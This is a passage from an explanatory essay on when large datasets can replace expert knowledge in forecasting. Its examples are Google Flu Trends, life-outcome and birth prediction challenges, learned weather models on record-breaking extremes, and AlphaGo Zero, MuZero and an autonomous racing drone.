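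But the Census Bureau did weight by education and race, and its survey's estimate was still more than ten points too high in late May. Bradley and colleagues suspect that the survey also reached too few rural people and too few supporters of the party whose voters were more reluctant, though they could not test this fully. Census agencies may not ask about political preference. To see how much the weighting mattered, the researchers weighted one round of the Axios-Ipsos survey only by age and gender, much as the Facebook survey did. The Axios-Ipsos estimate was then 2 points too high, while the Facebook survey's was 11 points too high in the same period. Most of the difference must therefore have come from how the surveys found people.

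The Facebook survey was only partly reliable for tracking changes and comparing places, which its organisers had said it did better than estimating national levels. It exaggerated how fast vaccination was rising, and its ranking of the states barely agreed with the CDC's in March, although the agreement was much better by May. Small samples don't guarantee accuracy either, since two of three other small or medium-sized online surveys also missed the official figure. Axios-Ipsos benefited from knowledge of which Americans are hard to reach and from the effort to reach them. This required knowledge of both survey methods and American society.

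### A forecast for a world that has changed

Any forecast from past records assumes that the patterns in them will continue. *Distribution shift* is a difference between the conditions in which people collected the data and those in which they use the model. The best-known example is Google Flu Trends, launched in 2008. Each week the CDC reports the percentage of doctor visits that are for flu-like illness, but at least a week late. Google hoped to estimate the current percentage from people's searches.

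Ginsberg, Mohebbi and colleagues presented the system in *Detecting influenza epidemics using search engine query data* (2009). Five of the paper's six authors worked at Google and one at the CDC. According to *Social media*, an article on tracking outbreaks, the team compared each of 50 million common search queries with the CDC's past figures and combined the 45 that matched best into a single formula. They fitted the formula to data from 2003 to 2007. When they tested it on data from 2007 and 2008, its estimates had an average correlation of 0.97 with the CDC's.

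In *The Parable of Google Flu*, a 2014 article in *Science*, the political scientist David Lazer and colleagues point out that Google's team was looking for matches among 50 million queries but had only 1,152 data points to match them to. If one irrelevant query in a million happened to follow the flu figures closely, there would be 50 such queries, more than the 45 in the formula. Many things besides flu rise every winter, and Lazer and colleagues describe the first version as "part flu detector, part winter detector." Google's team had found that searches about high school basketball matched the flu data, and removed them by hand. Lazer and colleagues think this should have been a warning.

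In 2009 a new strain, swine flu, spread outside the usual winter season, and Google Flu Trends missed it. Cook, Conrad and colleagues (2011) report in *Assessing Google Flu Trends Performance in the United States* that Google rebuilt the model that September with about 160 queries, using data from the start of the pandemic. But the new version's figure was too high in 100 of the 108 weeks between August 2011 and September 2013. In February 2013 *Nature* reported that it was predicting more than twice as many flu-related doctor visits as the CDC. Google revised the model in 2013 and again in 2014, then shut it down in 2015.

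Lazer and colleagues identified two main problems. The first, which they call "big data hubris", is the assumption that large datasets can replace traditional data collection instead of adding to it. The CDC's own figures from two or three weeks earlier predicted the current level of flu better than Google Flu Trends did. The second, which they call "algorithm dynamics", is that Google's engineers kept changing the search engine, which changed the data. In 2011 Google began suggesting further search terms to its users, and in early 2012 it began showing possible diagnoses to people who typed in symptoms such as "fever" or "cough". Both changes could have increased flu searches without any increase in flu. Searches for flu treatments, and for how to tell a cold from the flu, closely tracked the model's errors.

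This explanation is plausible but unproven. Google never published the 45 search terms, so outsiders could not check how each had changed. Google's engineers blamed news coverage, which may have made healthy people search for flu out of curiosity. Lazer and colleagues reply that earlier flu scares in the media had not thrown the model off, and that one alarming winter cannot explain errors lasting more than two years.

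A much simpler forecast was more accurate than Google Flu Trends. Katsikopoulos, Şimşek and colleagues (2022), in *Transparent modeling of influenza incidence*, tested the rule that this week's percentage of flu-related doctor visits will be the same as in the latest CDC report. The rule uses one number and has no parameters to estimate. From March 2007 to August 2015 it was wrong by 0.20 percentage points on average, while Google Flu Trends was wrong by 0.38. This comparison slightly favors the rule, because the rule was given the CDC's corrected figures, which came out later. With the figures available at the time, the average errors were 0.27 and 0.42. Flu-related visits averaged about 2 per cent of all visits over this period.

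The rule works because flu levels usually change only a little from one week to the next. It also adapts quickly when something new happens. For example, its forecast reflected swine flu within a week of the virus appearing in the CDC's reports, whereas a model fitted to years of winter epidemics had no basis for predicting flu in summer. Not every simple rule does well. When Katsikopoulos and colleagues instead used the figure from the same week a year earlier, the average error was 0.73 points, because one flu season can be very different from another.

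The search data did contain useful information. Kandula and Shaman (2019), in *Reappraising the utility of Google Flu Trends*, corrected Google's estimates each week using the previous three weeks of both Google and CDC figures. This reduced the error by 44 per cent overall and by 80 per cent in the bad season of 2012–13. The corrected estimates were more accurate than the CDC's own early figures, which rely on partial reports. *Adaptive nowcasting of influenza outbreaks using Google searches* describes a similar test with a model that kept relearning the relationship between searches and flu. Adding Google's data to past flu levels reduced the error by 16 to 53 per cent, depending on how much past data the model learned from. Millions of searches were therefore useful when combined with a small official series, but not as a replacement for it.

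An epidemiologist could have told Google that a new flu strain may spread in summer. The later errors called for an expert who knew how the search engine worked and when it had changed. Neither expert could have predicted how large the errors would be, but both could have told Google to keep checking its estimates against doctors' reports. The later studies suggest that this would have prevented most of the error.

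### Outcomes that the records barely determine

A dataset can cover the right people in a stable world and still contain little information about the outcome. Suppose that half the hospital's patients live alone. Of these, 40 per cent return within a year, compared with 20 per cent of the others. Researchers often score such forecasts with a measure called R²:

R² = 1 − (squared error of the forecast) / (squared error of always guessing the average)

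A perfect forecast has an R² of 1, and one that does no better than guessing the average has an R² of 0. The average here is 30 per cent, and always guessing it gives a mean squared error of 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21. Forecasting 40 per cent for the half of patients who live alone and 20 per cent for the rest reduces the error to (0.4 × 0.6 + 0.2 × 0.8) / 2 = 0.20. So R² is only about 0.05, even though living alone doubles the risk and the hospital knows both rates exactly. Records of another million patients would not raise it; the hospital would have to record something else about each patient. The E term in the Chinchilla scaling law is likewise the part of the error that more data cannot reduce.

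The sociologist Matthew Salganik and others ran the Fragile Families Challenge, a large test of how well data can predict people's lives. It used a study that has followed children born in large US cities between 1998 and 2000, with interviews and assessments at birth and at ages 1, 3, 5, 9 and 15. The organisers gave hundreds of researchers data on more than 4,200 families up to the child's ninth year and asked them to predict six outcomes at age 15, including school grades and whether the family had been evicted. None of the 160 submitted models was very accurate, and the best were only modestly better than a simple formula based on four variables that an expert in the field had chosen.

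This is a poor result for complicated algorithms, but it is only weak support for expertise, because the expert's formula did nearly as well as the best models when all of them predicted badly. Experts had also designed the study, which researchers have used in more than 1,700 publications, so its data already covered most of what social scientists think matters in a child's life.

The six outcomes might have been unusually hard to predict. To check, Cantrell, Anchuri and colleagues (2026) used the same study to predict 484 outcomes in *Machine Learning Models Trained on a Longitudinal Survey Dataset*, including health, friendships, household income and whether the child had ever been suspended from school. They trained up to 15,160 models for each outcome. The median R² was 0.03, and for 31 per cent of the outcomes the chosen model did no better than guessing the average.

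They also compared each winning model with a formula that used only the variable most strongly related to the outcome, as picked by a computer. The median improvement over this formula was 0.01. Even among the most predictable tenth of the outcomes, where the median R² was 0.35, the complex models improved on the one-variable formula by only 0.06.

Some outcomes were much easier to predict, such as whether the child's parents were married to each other (R² of 0.63) and the child's height (0.62). For height, the complex models at first seemed to have an advantage, because the best single variable, the child's sex, had an R² of only 0.33. Cantrell and colleagues then added one variable by hand, the child's height at age 9 relative to other children, which everyday knowledge of how children grow could have suggested. The resulting two-variable formula matched the best model.

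The results of these studies are hard to interpret because the dataset has far more variables than families. It has more than 15,000 variables, but Cantrell and colleagues have so far used only 2,121 families, half of the total, and are keeping the rest for a final check. That is about seven variables per family. Even if 15,000 variables had nothing to do with an outcome, about 40 of them would show a correlation with it of more than 0.065 in 2,121 families by chance, which makes weak but real predictors hard to distinguish from coincidences. This is the case in the last section's table where a simple formula beats a flexible model because there are too few records.

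The Fragile Families results do not by themselves show that lives are unpredictable. In *The Benchmarking Epistemology*, Freiesleben and Zezulka (2026) argue that drawing that conclusion requires first ruling out other explanations, including too small a sample and important variables that nobody recorded. A larger sample would address the first problem, and some countries keep records on everyone.

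*Births are difficult to predict* (Sivak, Cantrell and colleagues, 2026) reports a competition in which 147 researchers predicted which Dutch residents aged 18 to 45 would have a child between 2021 and 2023. Some teams used national registers, with decades of information on income, education, work, housing and family for about 4 million people in the training data. Others used a survey with known outcomes for only 987 people, but it covered health, values, relationships and whether people wanted children.

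The organisers scored the models with F1, which combines the share of actual parents that the model identified with the share of its predicted parents who had a child. A model scores close to 1 only if both shares are high. The best model trained on the registers identified 64 per cent of the people who had a child, but only 55 per cent of its predicted parents had one, which gives an F1 of 0.59. The best survey model identified 66 per cent of the people who had a child, and 91 per cent of its predicted parents had one, which gives an F1 of 0.76.

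Part of this gap is an artefact, because 22 per cent of the people in the survey had a child, against 15 per cent in the registers, and a high F1 is easier to reach when the outcome is more common. When Sivak and colleagues matched the survey's birth rate to the registers', its best model scored 0.63 (range of uncertainty 0.56 to 0.69), which is not clearly better than the registers' 0.59. But the register model, with 4 million records, still did no better than the survey model, with fewer than a thousand, and its errors were larger when both made predictions for the same people.

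More records helped up to a point. The best register model scored 0.50 when Sivak and colleagues trained it on a sample as small as the survey's, and 0.59 with all 4 million people. Adding records beyond about 100,000 people made almost no difference. Newer methods did not help either. Two teams tried models designed for long sequences, one of them a large language model trained on life histories written as text, and both scored 0.57.

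The survey's main advantage was that it asked people whether and when they intended to have a child, which the registers do not record. A formula using only the answer to this question scored 0.64, and just 38 per cent of the survey models did better. Two of the best models scored substantially lower when Sivak and colleagues removed the question. Demographers have long given intentions a central place in their theories of why people have children, so an expert would have known to ask about them. The government has no reason to record intentions, and the other information in the registers could not make up for their absence. Adding the register model's predictions to the survey model still raised its score from 0.63 to 0.68 among people for whom both sources were available.

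Experts also helped estimate how good a forecast of births could ever be. Couples who want a child may conceive in the first month or the third year, and some pregnancies end in miscarriage. Sivak and colleagues used medical research on these chances to simulate births in a population where only age, partnership, intentions and luck mattered. A model given everyone's age, partnership and intentions scored between 0.86 and 0.94 on a simulated survey, depending on how many births the researchers attributed to failed contraception. No model could do better under these assumptions, since the rest was luck.

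The best real models fell well short of this ceiling, so luck in conception and pregnancy accounts for only part of their errors. The true ceiling may be lower, because the simulation left out job losses, separations and changes of mind about having children. Some of the remaining errors may come from missing information. The competition's organisers excluded records of medical treatments and prescriptions from the register data because they were too sensitive, and nobody has yet tested how much these records would improve the forecasts.

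## Can past records replace the known laws of a physical system such as the weather?

Unlike demographers forecasting births, meteorologists have equations for what they predict. Air obeys the laws of fluid motion and heat, so a computer can calculate the next few days of weather from the present state of the atmosphere. Researchers can therefore compare these forecasts with ones made from past records.

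The simplest way to forecast without the laws is the *method of analogues*. A forecaster searches the records for a day when the weather was almost the same as today's and predicts that the same weather will follow. *The prediction of future from the past* (Cecconi, Cencini and colleagues, 2012) reports that forecasters worked roughly like this until the First World War, relying on their memory of similar weather maps. In the 1960s the meteorologist Edward Lorenz put the idea into mathematical form and tried it on old weather charts. It failed, and he concluded that the recorded history of the atmosphere probably contained no truly good matches.

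### How long the weather takes to repeat itself

Good matches exist in theory. In 1890 Henri Poincaré proved that, under fairly general conditions, a system that follows fixed laws and stays within fixed limits will eventually come back close to where it started. In 1947 Mark Kac proved a result now called *Kac's lemma*, which states that the average wait for a return to some set of states is one divided by the share of time the system spends in that set. If a system spends a thousandth of its time in the set, it comes back every thousand steps on average.

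Suppose that D independent numbers describe the weather, and that a past day counts as a match if each of them falls within a window around today's value. Write ε for the width of the window as a fraction of the number's whole range. With ε = 0.05, a past day matches on one number about one time in 20, and on all D numbers about one time in 20^D. The average wait is therefore

(1/ε)^D

steps. With one step per day, this gives:

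| D | Average wait in steps | In years |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 8,000 | 22 |
| 6 | 64 million | 175,000 |
| 20 | about 10²⁶ | about 3 × 10²³ |

Requiring a match to be twice as close multiplies the wait for one by 2^D, where D is the number of dimensions. That factor is 8 for three dimensions and about a million for twenty. More data help, but no archive could grow fast enough to provide close matches for a system with many dimensions.

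D is the number of effective dimensions, which is how many independent values are needed to describe the states the system actually visits. It can be much smaller than the number of variables. Cecconi and colleagues simulated two versions of a toy atmosphere designed by Lorenz. The version with 21 variables had about 3.1 effective dimensions, and 100 past states were enough to find a match within 1 per cent of the range. The version with 20 variables had about 6.6, and ten million states were not enough. The formula gives more than a million states for the 21-variable version because it leaves out a constant that differs between systems. It can therefore indicate how fast the required number of states grows, but not the exact number.

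Gammaitoni and Vulpiani (2024), in *Prediction and Inference*, estimate that D is between 1,000 and 10,000 for the real atmosphere. The meteorologist Huug van den Dool estimated in 1994 that it would take about 10³⁰ years of records to find a past match for the weather over a whole hemisphere, as closely as instruments can measure.

To forecast the weather from past records, a forecaster must first find a past state that closely matches the present one. By Kac's lemma, this is just as hard in a system without chaos, such as a long chain of springs that all oscillate at unrelated frequencies. Chaos, which people often blame for the limits of weather forecasting, is a separate problem. It makes small differences grow exponentially, so even a very good match eventually stops being useful.

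Tides are the best-known exception. Pierre-Simon Laplace had worked out their equations, but nobody could solve them for a real coastline. In the nineteenth century Lord Kelvin and George Darwin instead predicted the water level at a port by adding 10 or 20 regular oscillations, whose sizes they estimated from the port's past tides. Much later, researchers found that tides have only three or four effective dimensions at the scale that matters to ships. Kelvin and Darwin did not rely on records alone, because astronomers had worked out the frequencies of the oscillations from the motions of the Moon and Sun.

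Hosni and Vulpiani (2017), in *Forecasting in Light of Big Data*, used these results to argue against Anderson's claim that scientists could stop building models. They concluded that the best forecasts balance modelling and data in a way that depends on the problem. Their main example is Lewis Fry Richardson, who calculated a six-hour forecast for 20 May 1910 by hand and got it badly wrong. His equations were correct, but they also described fast waves in the air that are irrelevant to the weather and upset the calculation. In the 1940s and 1950s Jule Charney and John von Neumann succeeded with simplified equations that left these waves out.

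Richardson had too much detail in his equations, not too many observations, so Hosni and Vulpiani go too far in taking his story as evidence that too much data can make forecasts worse. It better supports their other point, that somebody has to choose which features of a system to describe, a choice they call "a sort of art".

### Learning a rule instead of waiting for a repeat

A forecaster who can learn from the records how one state leads to the next does not have to wait for the same state to return. *Contraction versus Recurrence* (Popovich, 2026) analyzes an *observer*, a procedure that keeps a running estimate of the system's state, predicts the next measurement, and corrects the estimate when the measurement arrives. The paper proves that, under certain conditions, the gap between the observer's current and final accuracy shrinks by a constant factor at each step. The number of steps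 needed then grows only with log(1/ε), whereas the wait for a matching state grows with (1/ε)^D.

Popovich demonstrates this on Lorenz's famous set of three equations, which has about two effective dimensions, with only one of the three variables visible. Finding a match ten times as close takes about 112 times as long, while the observer needs about 18 more steps. For a tolerance of one in a million, the wait for a match would be about two trillion steps, against 107 for the observer. Popovich points out that the two tolerances measure different things, since the tolerance for a match is the distance between two states and the observer's is how nearly its correction rule has settled. The results therefore show how fast the number of steps grows for each method, but they do not compare forecast errors.

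The saving requires that the system have few effective dimensions, that the measurements contain enough information about the hidden variables to correct the estimate, and that the rule be close to a straight-line relationship, at least over small changes. Measurements from a chaotic laser passed Popovich's test for whether a series of data qualifies, but the monthly count of sunspots failed it. Where the method works, it finds the present state faster, but chaos still limits how far ahead it can forecast. The atmosphere has far too many dimensions for the theorem to apply, so the theorem cannot explain the success of weather models that learn from data.

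### Where learned weather models get their physics

Since about 2022, neural networks such as GraphCast, Pangu-Weather and FuXi have matched or beaten the best physics-based forecasts on average error. The networks produce a forecast in minutes on a single graphics processor, while the physics-based models need a supercomputer. They are usually compared with the model of the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF). On one measure of error, Google's WeatherNext 2 improved on ECMWF's three-day forecasts of temperature over land by 25 per cent. Google DeepMind reports in *AI model achieves breakthrough in forecasting cyclones* (2026) that its cyclone forecasts can give an extra day of warning.

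Most of these networks learned from ERA5, ECMWF's reconstruction of the world's past weather, rather than from raw measurements. Instruments measure the atmosphere only at scattered places and times, so ECMWF fills the gaps with a physical model. The model makes a short forecast, the system adjusts it to fit the latest observations, and the next forecast starts from the result. Meteorologists call this *data assimilation*. It resembles Popovich's observer on a much larger scale, except that physical laws supply the rule for predicting the next measurement. Repeating the process over past decades produces a *reanalysis*, a complete map of the atmosphere every few hours.

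The values in a reanalysis therefore come largely from the equations where no instrument was nearby. *FuXiWeather2* (2026) calls the networks trained on reanalysis "essentially reanalysis emulators". Most also need physics each time they make a forecast, because they start from a map of the current weather that a physics-based system has computed by data assimilation. The networks have replaced only the step of solving the equations forward in time.

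Even that achievement seems to conflict with Kac's lemma. FuXi learned from 39 years of weather at four maps a day, or about 57,000 maps, which is far too few to find a match for the whole globe. But a network only needs local patterns to repeat. GraphCast, for example, works in six-hour steps and applies the same learned function all over the world, so it can use storms over the Pacific to learn about storms over the Atlantic. A map at ERA5's resolution has about a million grid points, which gives a network billions of local examples, although many are nearly identical. Learning from these local examples probably explains much of the networks' success, and it relies on the assumption that air follows the same rules everywhere, which is very general physical knowledge.

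### Forecasts straight from the instruments

Researchers can test how much the networks depend on reanalysis by leaving it out. *Skillful high-resolution weather forecasting independent of physical models* (Zhao, Xiang and colleagues, 2026) does this with ObsCast, which forecasts the weather over the United States or Europe up to 18 hours ahead. One network learns to reproduce weather stations' measurements from satellite images, radar and other stations nearby, then maps conditions about every 5 kilometres. Another network learns from these maps how the weather develops. No physics-based model supplies data at any stage.

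Over the United States, ObsCast forecast wind, humidity and temperature near the ground more accurately than three physics-based systems, including the US weather agency's detailed regional model. The main exception was temperature beyond 14 hours, where the regional model was slightly better when Zhao and colleagues checked both against weather stations. ObsCast forecast rain better for only the first four to eight hours, and its errors were large along the northern border because it had little information about weather arriving from Canada. The researchers had anticipated this kind of problem and used their knowledge of meteorology to choose the inputs, giving ObsCast balloon and satellite data from a wider area because conditions higher up and farther away affect the later hours of a forecast.

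Global forecasts for several days ahead are harder. ECMWF's GraphDOP learns only from observations, but Zhao and colleagues report that global models of this kind still trail physics-based systems by a wide margin and work on coarse grids of around 100 kilometres. Other developers combine observations with physics-based analyses. *HealDA* (2026) describes a network that computes the starting map directly from observations but was trained to reproduce ERA5. FuXiWeather2 learns from both raw observations and reanalysis. According to Google, its WeatherNext 3, released in August 2026, takes in live satellite images, makes a new forecast every hour and learns directly from weather station data. Gizmodo reports that it still uses conventional analyses as well.

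### Who forecasts record-breaking weather better?

Networks that learn from past weather might fail when the weather is unprecedented. Zhang, Fischer and colleagues (2026), in *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes*, tested this with GraphCast, Pangu-Weather, FuXi and HRES, ECMWF's most detailed single forecast. For each place on land and each month, they found the highest and lowest temperatures and the strongest wind between 1979 and 2017, then looked for cases in 2018 and 2020 that broke these records. In 2020 there were 162,751 cases of record heat, counting each place and time separately.

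GraphCast and FuXi had smaller temperature errors than the physics-based model HRES over the whole of 2020, but HRES did better on the record-breaking cases at almost every forecast range. All three networks tested underestimated record heat, and by more the further a temperature exceeded the old record. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the networks behave as if their forecasts were capped near the most extreme value in their training data, a limit that physical equations don't have.

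Part of the gap, however, comes from comparing two kinds of forecast. HRES simulates a single possible outcome, whereas the three networks learned by minimising squared error, which is smallest when a forecast is the average of all possible outcomes.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a city reaches 42 °C on 100 days out of 1,000 and 36 °C on the others, and that the old record is 40 °C. A simulated run also shows 42 °C on 100 days, but it is right on only 50 of them. When the run shows 42 °C, a network given the same information forecasts 39 °C, below the record, because the two temperatures are equally likely. Of the other 900 days, 50 turn out hot, so the network forecasts about 36.3 °C on all 900.

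| Forecast | Mean squared error, all days | Mean squared error, the 100 hot days | Records forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single run | 3.6 | 18.0 | 100 (50 correct) |
| Average | 2.6 | 20.6 | 0 |

The network's error is smaller overall but larger on the hot days, and it never forecasts a record. Yet the two forecasts contain the same information, because anyone who knows how the network works can read its 39 °C as an even chance of 42 °C. Judging forecasts only on the hot days also rewards exaggeration, since someone who predicted 42 °C every day would get a perfect score. Statisticians call this the *forecaster's dilemma*. Zhang and colleagues knew about it and ran other checks, and HRES still performed better, including when they selected cases by what the models had forecast and when they counted false alarms as well as misses.

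Biegert, Allen and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Fair Comparisons of AI- and Physics-Based Weather Models for Extreme Events*, converted each single forecast into a set of probabilities before scoring it. They compared the same three networks and HRES, also for 2020. GraphCast and FuXi gave the most informative forecasts of extremes in most settings, and the ranking barely changed for record-breaking values alone. Because the researchers derived the probabilities from the same year that they scored, their results measure how much information each forecast contained, not how useful it would have been at the time.

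Another solution is to compare models that already forecast a range of outcomes. Weather services run a physics-based model many times from slightly different starting points to produce an *ensemble*, and newer networks produce ensembles too. Wessel, Spuler and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models on record breaking heat*, compared ECMWF's 50-member physics-based ensemble with two Google models, WeatherNext 2 and WeatherGen, for heat over land in 2022. Depending on how far ahead the forecast was made, 39 to 45 per cent of record temperatures were higher than in any of the ECMWF runs, compared with 9 to 17 per cent for WeatherNext 2 and 11 to 21 per cent for WeatherGen. WeatherNext 2 also forecast records about as often as they occurred, which counts against a cap, at least for heat.

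Physics-based forecasts improve greatly when forecasters correct them with past data. Wessel and colleagues adjusted the ECMWF ensemble using its errors in 2018 and 2019. The share of record-breaking values that exceeded every forecast in the ensemble then fell to between 9 and 16 per cent, as low as for WeatherNext 2. The neural networks' probabilities were still more accurate, partly because the corrected ensemble predicted too many records.

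The result also depends on what counts as the true temperature. Wessel and colleagues mainly took it from the starting maps of ECMWF's current model. When they used ERA5 instead, the networks lost most of their advantage, and the physics-based ensemble forecast some night-time records better. The two datasets often differ on whether a record occurred. ERA5 contains about 623,000 record-breaking cases for 2022 and the other maps about 796,000, but only 317,000 are in both.

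The networks also beat the physics-based ensemble when checked against measurements from 5,778 weather stations, a more independent test. But half of the record temperatures at these stations were higher than every forecast in the networks' ensembles, and 62 to 63 per cent were higher than every forecast in the physics-based one.

For heat, the evidence favors the newer networks, though it comes from a single year and ECMWF has since made its ensemble more detailed. This may not hold for other kinds of weather. In *AI and physics-based weather forecasting* (2026), ECMWF's physics-based ensemble forecast wind speeds considerably better than ECMWF's own learned model, although most of the difference disappeared after statistical correction. Zhang and his co-author Sebastian Engelke told Physics World (2026) that they are now testing ensemble networks, which they suspect have similar limits.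 Engelke says in a KIT (2026) press release that physics-based models "remain indispensable" for the most extreme events until better models exist.

Weather that breaks a record in one place may also be familiar to a network trained on data from the whole world. July heat that would break the record in London is ordinary in southern Spain, so it appears many times in global training data. GraphCast forecast the unprecedented rain in Dubai in 2024 well, possibly because similar storms had happened elsewhere. An article from the University of Chicago's Institute for Climate and Sustainable Growth likewise reports that AI weather models can predict unprecedented events by learning from other regions. Conditions that have never occurred anywhere are a harder test.

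### A warmer ocean

Predicting the effect of an intervention, such as warming the whole ocean, is a harder test than forecasting the next few days. The climate scientist Gavin Schmidt (2026), in *AI and climate modeling update*, describes a project that ran this test on several networks trained on ERA5. The networks did well at the short-term forecasts they were designed for, but when the researchers raised the ocean temperature uniformly, the networks' responses differed widely and were mostly unreliable.

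Schmidt explains that the networks learn correlations and rely on them persisting. Tomorrow's weather is usually much like today's, so a network learns to keep its forecast close to present conditions. When researchers suddenly raise the ocean temperature, the air in a physics-based model warms too, while a network tends to forecast as if nothing had changed. One possible remedy is to train networks on simulations in which the ocean temperature changes abruptly and almost at random. Such changes never happen in nature, but they may help a network separate what the ocean causes from what tends to accompany it. The simulations would have to come from physics-based models. Schmidt adds that none of the networks can yet show how the climate responds to carbon dioxide or reproduce the last ice age.

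## Why do games and some engineered systems need so little expert knowledge?

When researchers asked what would happen if the whole ocean warmed at once, the weather networks had no example to learn from. A program that plays a board game can produce the examples it lacks by playing unusual moves and learning where they lead.

### How AlphaGo Zero learned Go

In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a 19-by-19 grid, and the one who controls more of the board at the end wins. In 2016 DeepMind's program AlphaGo, which had first learned to imitate human experts, beat Lee Sedol, the winner of 18 international titles. *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, 2017) describes its successor, AlphaGo Zero, which learned only by playing against itself. This is a form of *reinforcement learning*, in which a program learns by trying actions and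 receiving rewards or penalties.

AlphaGo Zero consists of a neural network and a search. The network starts with random settings. For any position, it gives a probability p for each possible move and a value v, which is close to 1 if the player is likely to win and close to −1 if the player is likely to lose.

The search looks ahead from the current position by simulating 1,600 possible continuations, which takes about 0.4 seconds. At each step of a simulation, the program follows the move with the highest score:

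Q + c × P × √M / (1 + N)

Q is the average value of the positions that earlier simulations reached through this move. P is the network's probability for the move, N is the number of simulations that have tried it, M is the number that have tried any move from this position, and c is a constant. When a simulation reaches a new position, the network evaluates it and the program updates the averages for the moves that led there.

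Suppose there are only two moves, c is 1, and the program has run 100 simulations. The network gave move A a probability of 0.9, and 80 simulations have tried it, with an average value of 0.10. Move B had a probability of 0.1, and 20 simulations have tried it, with an average of 0.20. The scores are

A: 0.10 + 0.9 × 10 / 81 ≈ 0.21

B: 0.20 + 0.1 × 10 / 21 ≈ 0.25

so the next simulation tries B. The network's first guess decides where the search begins, but good results can overrule it. After the last simulation, the program usually plays the move that it has simulated most often.

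It plays both sides in this way until the game ends and the rules decide the winner. For every position it then has the share of simulations that went to each move, π, and the result z, which is 1 for a win and −1 for a loss. It adjusts the network to reduce

(z − v)² − Σ π log p

plus a small penalty for large settings. The squared term shrinks as the network gets better at predicting the winner, and the sum shrinks as its probabilities get closer to the search's choices. The network therefore learns to suggest at once the moves that previously took 1,600 simulations to find, and the next search starts from these better suggestions. Each new version plays 400 games against the best one so far and replaces it only if it wins more than 55 per cent.

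After 36 hours of training, AlphaGo Zero was stronger than the program that had beaten Lee Sedol. After three days and 4.9 million games, it beat that program 100 games to 0. Silver and colleagues also trained the same kind of network to imitate human experts. This network was better at predicting experts' moves and played better at first, but the self-taught one overtook it within 24 hours. Learning to predict experts therefore led to worse play than learning from results, which is consistent with Sutton's essay.

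People gave the program the rules of Go and a great deal of knowledge about methods, but no knowledge of how to play well. Silver and colleagues say they supplied the rules, a scoring system that works even if the players stop early, the shape of the board, and the fact that rotating or reflecting a position does not change its value. They left out even the standard advice against filling in one's own "eyes", the empty points that keep a group of stones alive. They also used a network design from image recognition, which raised the program's rating by over 600 points compared with the older AlphaGo's type of network. At that gap, the stronger player wins more than 95 per cent of games.

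### Why prediction is enough in Go

A Go program can return to the same position and try two different moves, whereas we can observe a patient's outcome under only one of two treatments. Each move is also an intervention, because the program places the stone itself, and the final position completely determines the result.

Records of human games are less useful for this purpose. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a fashionable opening lowers everyone's chance of winning by 5 percentage points. Strong players win 65 per cent of their games with it and 70 per cent without it, and weak players win 25 and 30 per cent. If 80 per cent of the people who play the opening are strong, but only 20 per cent of those who avoid it, the records will show

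with the opening: 0.8 × 65 + 0.2 × 25 = 57 per cent

without it: 0.2 × 70 + 0.8 × 30 = 38 per cent

When players differ in skill, skill is a confounder that can make a bad opening look excellent. In AlphaGo Zero's games, the same program plays both sides, so neither side is more skilled. The program also adds random noise to the network's probabilities before each search, so it sometimes tries moves it would otherwise ignore. A network that accurately predicts who will win after a move therefore also predicts the effect of choosing that move.

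### Which conditions matter most?

According to Hernán and colleagues, Go has known rules, all the relevant information and unlimited trial and error, and complex systems lack all three. They add that known laws are not always enough. In 2018 nobody could predict when and where a Chinese space station would fall to Earth, although physicists know the laws of motion and the station was only about 250 kilometres up.

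A later DeepMind program, MuZero, searches with a learned model instead of the rules of the game. *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues, 2019) compares it with AlphaZero, a version of AlphaGo Zero that also plays chess and shogi (Japanese chess). AlphaZero's search uses the rules to work out the position after each move, exclude illegal moves and recognise the end of a game. In MuZero's model, one network turns the current position into a list of numbers, and another turns that list and a proposed move into a new list. The numbers need not describe the board, because training only requires that they lead to good predictions of the next move, the points scored and the eventual winner.

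MuZero matched AlphaZero at chess and shogi and was slightly stronger at Go. At Go, it did as well as a search using the real rules, even when given 10 seconds per move, about a hundred times as long as in training. It also beat the previous best program on 42 of 57 Atari video games.

The computer running the games still enforced the rules, however. It gave MuZero the legal moves in the actual position and reported who had won. MuZero could do without the rules inside its search because it had an enormous number of games in which the computer applied them correctly. For each Atari game it used 20 billion frames, about ten years of continuous play at 60 frames a second. When Schrittwieser and colleagues limited a version of MuZero to 200 million frames, its median score fell from about 20 times that of human testers to about 7 times.

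Trials that are easy to run and give reliable results therefore seem to matter more than giving a program the rules. Go and chess allow such trials because people invented these games and can easily program a computer to run them. MuZero's learned model was probably less accurate on Atari games than on Go, since longer searches helped much less on Atari.

Programs can also do well without all the relevant information, and some have beaten professional poker players without seeing their cards. The hidden cards make the results vary, but they do not bias a program's estimate of what a bet achieves on average, because the program chooses its own bets and cannot base them on cards it does not see. When a program learns from someone else's choices, its estimates can be confounded, because that person may have based those choices on information missing from the records.

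### From a simulator to a real drone

Engineers can crash a simulated drone a million times, which they could not do with a real one. Kaufmann, Bauersfeld and colleagues (2023) used this approach in *Champion-level drone racing using deep reinforcement learning* to build Swift, a drone that races through a course of seven gates without a pilot. One hundred simulated drones flew at once, and their 100 million total steps took 50 minutes on one workstation. The program received rewards for approaching the next gate, keeping the gate in its camera's view and flying smoothly, and a penalty for crashing.

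The simulator contained a lot of expert knowledge. Kaufmann and colleagues used standard equations for the motion of a four-propeller drone and modelled its battery and motors. Aerodynamic forces are hard to derive from physical laws, so the team estimated them from real flights, using formulas whose terms they chose based on their understanding of the physics.

A program that learns in a simulator may still exploit features that a real drone does not have. Kaufmann and colleagues trained one version with simplified physics and perfect knowledge of the drone's position. When they added either realistic aerodynamic forces or realistic sensor errors, it could no longer finish a single lap. A conventional method that calculates the fastest path in advance failed in the same way.

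To close the gap, they flew the real drone around the track for about 50 seconds while external cameras measured its exact position. They compared these measurements with the simulator's predictions and the drone's own estimates of its position. They then added the typical differences to the simulator and trained the program for another 20 million steps. Swift won 15 of 25 races against three human champions, who had practised on the track for a week. Its best race time was half a second faster than any of theirs.

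Fifty seconds of real data were enough because physics had already supplied most of what the program needed, and the data only had to correct the remaining errors. Engineers wrote the simulator, gave the drone a map of the track and designed the filter that combines its camera and motion sensors, though no pilot taught Swift to fly. Swift also depended on conditions staying the same. A change in lighting, which human pilots adapt to, could make it fail, and unlike them it had not learned to continue after a crash.

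### Cars among people

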